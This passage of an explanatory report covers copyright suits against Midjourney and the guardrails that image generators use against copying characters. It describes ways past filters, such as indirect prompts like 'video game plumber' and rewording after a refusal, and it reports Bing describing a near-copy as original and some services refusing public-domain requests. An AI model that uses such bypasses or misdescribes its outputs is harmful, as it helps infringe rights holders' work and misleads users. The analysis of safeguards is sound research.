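The fan art defence depends on who makes the copy. If the user does, as Guadamuz argues, then Midjourney can be liable only for infringement by that user. A fair use by the user is not infringement, so the company would escape liability for that picture. If Midjourney makes the copy, a court would examine the company's own purpose, which is commercial, and the user's purpose, such as making a joke, would help the company much less. Midjourney's defence is therefore strongest if it first persuades the court that the user makes the copy and the company only supplies the tool.

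Midjourney also argues from industry custom. In a June 2026 filing, it claimed that if the studios train AI on other people's work, this is "powerful evidence" that their industry considers the practice fair. It also accuses them of "unclean hands", a doctrine that can deny relief to a party guilty of related misconduct. David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer, has called the search for such evidence a "fishing expedition". In June, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's page on *Disney Enterprises Inc. et al v. Midjourney Inc*, and Midjourney asked for a review. Even if Midjourney gets the evidence, a studio's training practices would be weak evidence of whether it considers near-copies of its films acceptable.

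### What other courts have decided

Midjourney cites two California rulings from June 2025, in which judges called the training of language models "highly transformative" (*Kadrey v. Meta*) and "spectacularly" transformative (*Bartz v. Anthropic*). Meta and Anthropic both won on training, but neither judge had to decide whether fair use covers outputs like Southen's.

In *Bartz*, the authors did not allege that Anthropic's Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and Judge William Alsup noted that they would have had a different case if its outputs had been infringing. Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey*, the evidence was that Meta's model would not repeat more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for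 Meta largely because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to their market, and he warned that other plaintiffs might win.

In a May 2025 report that does not bind judges, the US Copyright Office concluded that some AI training would be fair use and some would not. It also said that a model's internal numbers can themselves infringe if the model has memorized substantial protected expression, much as Cooper and Grimmelmann argue.

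European courts have disagreed on that point. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine songs and that this was a form of copying. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the lyrics ChatGPT produced, because simple prompts were enough to obtain them. The ruling is the clearest judicial rejection of the argument that the user is at fault, though it concerns text rather than images and applies German law.

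A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because the model does not store the photographs it was trained on. During the trial, Getty had dropped its main claims about training and outputs, so the judge did not decide whether producing a near-copy would infringe. Neither ruling binds the California court that will decide the Midjourney case.

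That court had not ruled on fair use by mid-October 2026. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney asked the court in July to reject the contributory infringement claim. The company relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*, a case about an internet provider's liability for its customers' music piracy. The request was still pending in October. Even if the court granted it, the direct infringement claim would remain, and for that claim the studios need to prove that Midjourney itself did the copying.

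The studios will soon have much better evidence about training. On 29 September 2026 the magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The copy must include captions, and a named person must swear that the company left nothing out.

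Southen's tests used an early release of version 6, which falls within that range. The studios' experts should be able to count how often a particular film frame appears in the data and look for unlicensed copies of it. They could also test whether Midjourney reproduces pictures that appear only once. The public will learn the answers only if they come out in court filings or at a trial.

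## Did the guardrails added later solve the problem?

A guardrail blocks or alters certain requests or outputs without removing anything from the trained model. In the January 2024 test by Tom's Hardware, ChatGPT refused when asked for Mickey Mouse by name and offered an original character instead, while Bing drew Mickey. Both services ran DALL-E 3, so the difference came from the software around the model.

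Warner Bros. Discovery's 2025 complaint, *WBE v. Midjourney*, lists three protections that it says other companies use: leaving the studio's works out of training, rejecting prompts that ask for its characters, and screening the finished images and videos. Only the first changes what the model learns, and a company that has already trained its model would have to train it again. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* suggests that OpenAI may find it easier to block characters than to remove them from the training data.

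### The kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrail is a list of blocked words, and the service refuses any prompt that contains one. A list can stop a direct prompt for Mario, but it won't stop "video game plumber" unless the company also blocks ordinary words. Midjourney did this when it banned the word "Afghan" to prevent copies of *Afghan Girl*, a famous copyrighted photograph, according to *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Such a ban also blocks requests for an Afghan hound, and the paper cites research showing that these bans don't fully prevent copies of copyrighted images.

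A second method is to rewrite the prompt before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. It gave the chatbot a hidden instruction not to name or describe copyrighted characters, and to describe "a specific different character" with, for example, another hair style or colour. Rewriting can catch a description as well as a name if the chatbot identifies the character, but the prompt "video game plumber" still produced Mario.

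He and colleagues had found that rewriting alone was not enough. Three researchers at the insurer Munich Re, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, tried combining it with other methods on the same 50 characters. They replaced each name with ten keywords and added an instruction to make the design original and legally distinct. They also used a negative prompt, which steers the picture away from something, in this case the character's name. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one estimate for the wanted prompt and another for the unwanted one. The program then combines them:

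estimate = 7.5 × (estimate for the wanted prompt) − 6.5 × (estimate for the unwanted prompt)

People who knew the characters judged whether the pictures infringed. Together, the three methods cut the rate of infringing pictures by about 98% compared with only naming the character. The rate fell to zero on Stable Diffusion 2, but not on Stable Diffusion 3 or PixArt, another open model. The instruction alone, added to a prompt that named the character, cut the rate by 85% on Stable Diffusion 2 and by only 8% on Stable Diffusion 3. Sarna and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize more. If so, results from these older models may overstate how well the method works. A negative prompt also has to name what the model should avoid, so it can't protect a work that nobody thought to list.

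Developers can also train a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests it should decline and adjusting it until it declines similar ones. This can work better than an instruction, but users tend to find ways around it, and the memorized material stays in the model. In a chatbot, separate parts may handle refusing requests and generating images. When the Tom's Hardware reporter asked Microsoft's Copilot for Mickey Mouse smoking a cigarette, it wrote a refusal and, below it, displayed four pictures of Mickey smoking.

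An output filter checks the finished image and blocks it if it matches protected material. Because the check doesn't depend on the prompt, it can catch Mario however the user asked for him. The filter can look for near-copies by comparing the image with a store of existing ones, or for resemblances to characters by using a model that recognises them. Sarna and colleagues note that measures of the distance between two images miss some obvious infringements, while models that interpret images raise false alarms.

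### A patch at Bing?

The first sign of a new guardrail came soon after Southen and Marcus posted their DALL-E 3 results. Katie Conrad, a professor of English at the University of Kansas, noticed that the prompt "Italian video game character" no longer produced the original Mario image in Bing, and that the image itself had become unavailable. Conrad and Marcus asked whether Microsoft had found a general solution or had patched a few prompts and images.

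Conrad's further tests suggested a patch. The same prompt still produced figures close to Mario, with some changes, and other prompts produced apparent copies of DC Comics characters. In the Tom's Hardware test that month, Bing also drew Mario for "video game plumber". Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have announced a change, so the patch is an inference from what users saw. Bing also gave Conrad unreliable answers about the pictures, describing one apparent copy as original and making contradictory statements about what users could do with the images.

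OpenAI had just promised to drive regurgitation "to zero", but Conrad and Marcus doubted that guardrails could do it. They thought that guardrails are usually too strict or too lax, and that developers end up fixing one example at a time.

### Narayanan and Kapoor against Marcus and Southen

The most detailed argument about guardrails was between critics of the AI industry. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote a sceptical blog then called AI Snake Oil. In *Generative AI’s end-run around copyright won’t be resolved by the courts*, they argued that "output similarity" (outputs resembling particular works) distracted from the real injustice, which was training on people's work without paying them.

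They argued that a company could stop its products from producing copies and keep the same business model, but would probably fail if it had to license all its training data. They feared that *The New York Times* would win its claim over copied outputs but lose the one over training, and that companies would then add filters and carry on while the public thought the problem was solved. They accepted that generating copyrighted characters was a problem, but thought artists were harmed more by training and by losing work to the models.

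Narayanan and Kapoor also called output similarity "easily fixable", though they acknowledged that some experts disagreed. They considered an output filter much more robust than instructions or training a model to refuse. They wrote that detecting a close match to a training image was a solved problem. They said the same of recognising copyrighted characters, because ChatGPT had recognised the characters in all nine of the Midjourney images they took from Marcus and Southen's article. They therefore called building a filter for such characters "trivial".

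Marcus first objected in a comment below the post. He wrote that he and Southen had discussed filtering in their article and doubted its reliability, especially for recent or little-known works, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had tested only the easiest cases. The next day he published a longer reply, *No, multimodal ChatGPT is not going to “trivially” solve Generative AI's copyright problems*, based on joint work with Southen.

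Southen had spent about 45 minutes giving ChatGPT other Midjourney images and asking where they came from. It identified some but gave a vague answer or the wrong source for others, including images that Marcus said his children would have recognised instantly. It also struggled with one of Southen's own artworks for *Jupiter Ascending*, which took $184 million at the box office. Marcus conceded that a filter might be trivial for the most popular characters in their most familiar forms, but not for all copyrighted material.

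He also objected that a filter would probably flag some original pictures by mistake. It might cost too much as well, since Midjourney would have to consult OpenAI's model for every image, if OpenAI allowed it.

Neither test was large. Nine famous images can't establish that a filter works in general, and Marcus did not report how many images Southen tried. Southen's test also addressed only half of the argument. ChatGPT had to name a source from memory, but a generator company can compare each new picture with its own training data. The company could find a near-copy of an unknown photograph this way without knowing who the photographer was. It could not learn from the comparison whether the photograph was under copyright, or whether a new picture of a character infringed.

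### ChatGPT, Sora and Google since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor expected OpenAI to prioritize the problem. More than a year later, ChatGPT's treatment of famous characters was still inconsistent. For *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025), an Axios reporter repeatedly asked ChatGPT in March 2025 to redraw photographs in the style of *The Simpsons*. It refused once, citing copyright and trademark, and otherwise complied. That month OpenAI also faced a backlash over pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli and began to block requests for the styles of living artists.

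In October 2025, Landymore reported in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Generate Copyrighted Characters on ChatGPT* that ChatGPT at first refused to draw Snoopy, then drew him after a small change to the request. It drew SpongeBob when simply asked. Landymore wondered whether OpenAI couldn't enforce its rule or wasn't trying very hard. The test can't settle that, but the first refusal shows that ChatGPT could recognise Snoopy, so the failure had another cause.

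OpenAI was tightening the rules for its video app, Sora 2, at about the same time. Copyrighted characters filled the app in its first days. OpenAI had planned to let rights holders opt out, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that their characters could be used only if they opted in. About a week after the launch, 404 Media reported in *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* that users were complaining that the app refused many prompts, including some for public-domain characters. Marcus had predicted that guardrails would block legitimate prompts like these.

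Google's response to Disney shows how quickly a company can block famous characters when it has a reason to. Google's tools readily drew Disney's characters until Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025. Afterwards, they refused such requests because of "concerns from third-party content providers", as TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters* reported. TechRadar described the block as total, but *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, from the Disney fan site WDWNT, found that the tools refused Marvel and *Star Wars* characters while still allowing classic Disney characters and pictures of the theme parks.

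A character can also be licensed to one service and not another. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* describes how, in the same month as the letter, Disney announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and a three-year licence for certain characters. Even a filter that recognised characters perfectly would still have to account for whether the company has permission to draw them.

OpenAI now uses the kind of filter that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, at least for its general content rules. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on its image generator, describes checks at three points. A language model reviews the request, and a second model reviews any text and images that go into the generator, then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The system builds on the previous version's, which OpenAI described in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* in April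 2026. OpenAI can evidently afford to check each picture, so Marcus's worry about cost no longer holds for OpenAI.

How well these checks stop copies is unknown. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to break its rules, and the larger of its two new models showed the user a forbidden image for 1.09% of them. The published categories include sexual images, hate, violence, extremism and political content, but not copyright, so the results don't measure how often the checks fail to block protected characters.

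Later tests support what Marcus said about false alarms. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that famous characters can be blocked, though the blocks have been much less complete than "easily fixable" implied. The tests don't settle the main disagreement, because they again used characters that any reporter would recognise. None examined whether a service would suppress a near-copy of an obscure photograph.

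Research offers a possible way to catch such copies without a list of protected works. As an image generator starts to remove noise, it makes one estimate of the noise with the user's prompt and another with no prompt. Chen and colleagues describe a method that measures the distance between the two:

*m* = ‖(estimate with the prompt) − (estimate without it)‖

Prompts that trigger memorized images tend to give a larger *m*, even at the first step. If *m* is above a chosen threshold, the program alters the prompt until *m* falls below it. A lower threshold suppresses more copies, but the picture may no longer show what the user asked for. Chen and colleagues reduced this loss in Stable Diffusion by searching for new prompts with a similar meaning and by steering the picture away from the original one. Their method targets memorized images, so it would not necessarily stop a new picture of Mario,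 but it could in principle catch the otter.

The startup CopySight has built a tool that assesses whether AI-made media might infringe copyright, according to *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?* (Cheng, 2026). This partly addresses Marcus and Southen's complaint that users have no such tool, but users still have to check the pictures themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about training has also held up in at least one case. Music publishers sued Anthropic over its chatbot Claude's use of song lyrics. In December 2024, the two sides agreed that Anthropic would maintain guardrails against reproducing the lyrics. This resolved part of the copyright claim, but the Center for Art Law notes that the agreement did not stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics, and the dispute over training continues.

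### Midjourney's measures

Midjourney blocked some words by January 2024, but apparently not the names of characters. The Tom's Hardware reporter never got an error when asking for characters by name, while other users who asked for images of Hitler got no response. Chen and colleagues report that Midjourney banned the word "Afghan" but don't say when. The ban may be older than Southen's tests, so it is weak evidence that Midjourney responded to his tests.

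It is less clear whether Midjourney blocked "screencap". The one-word prompt stopped giving Southen's results, and he predicted that Midjourney would block the term. But Warner Bros. still included "screencap" prompts in its September 2025 complaint (Belanger, 2025, *Warner Bros. sues Midjourney to stop AI knockoffs of Batman, Scooby-Doo*). Midjourney may have changed how its model handles the single word without blocking it in longer prompts.

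Before suing Midjourney in June 2025, Disney and Universal asked it to reject prompts for their characters and to screen its outputs. They allege that it declined, although it already filtered violence and nudity. In August, Midjourney responded that it can't actively police its service, Bloomberg Government reported. Its existing filters make that hard to accept as a technical claim. Midjourney also argued that a picture's legality can depend on its use. This argument is stronger, because a filter can't determine how someone will use a picture.

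Midjourney's video generator, launched a week after the lawsuit, is the strongest evidence that the company could block characters. According to Warner Bros. Discovery, it at first refused to animate many images of the studio's characters. On 13 August 2025, Midjourney announced an improvement to its video moderation that would mean "fewer blocked jobs". The studio alleges that Midjourney deliberately removed the protection with this change. The announcement confirms that Midjourney loosened its moderation, but the quoted words do not mention copyright.

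Warner Bros. also says that simple requests for Superman, Batman or Scooby-Doo still produced them, and that "classic comic book superhero battle" produced several DC characters without naming any. Midjourney's public "Explore" page blocked searches for some characters' names, though the studio called this protection "spotty and suspicious" and easy to get around. Those blocks make the studio's claim that Midjourney offers "zero protection" somewhat overstated. The studio chose these examples for a lawsuit, and they show how Midjourney behaved in September 2025, not necessarily how its latest version treats the same requests.
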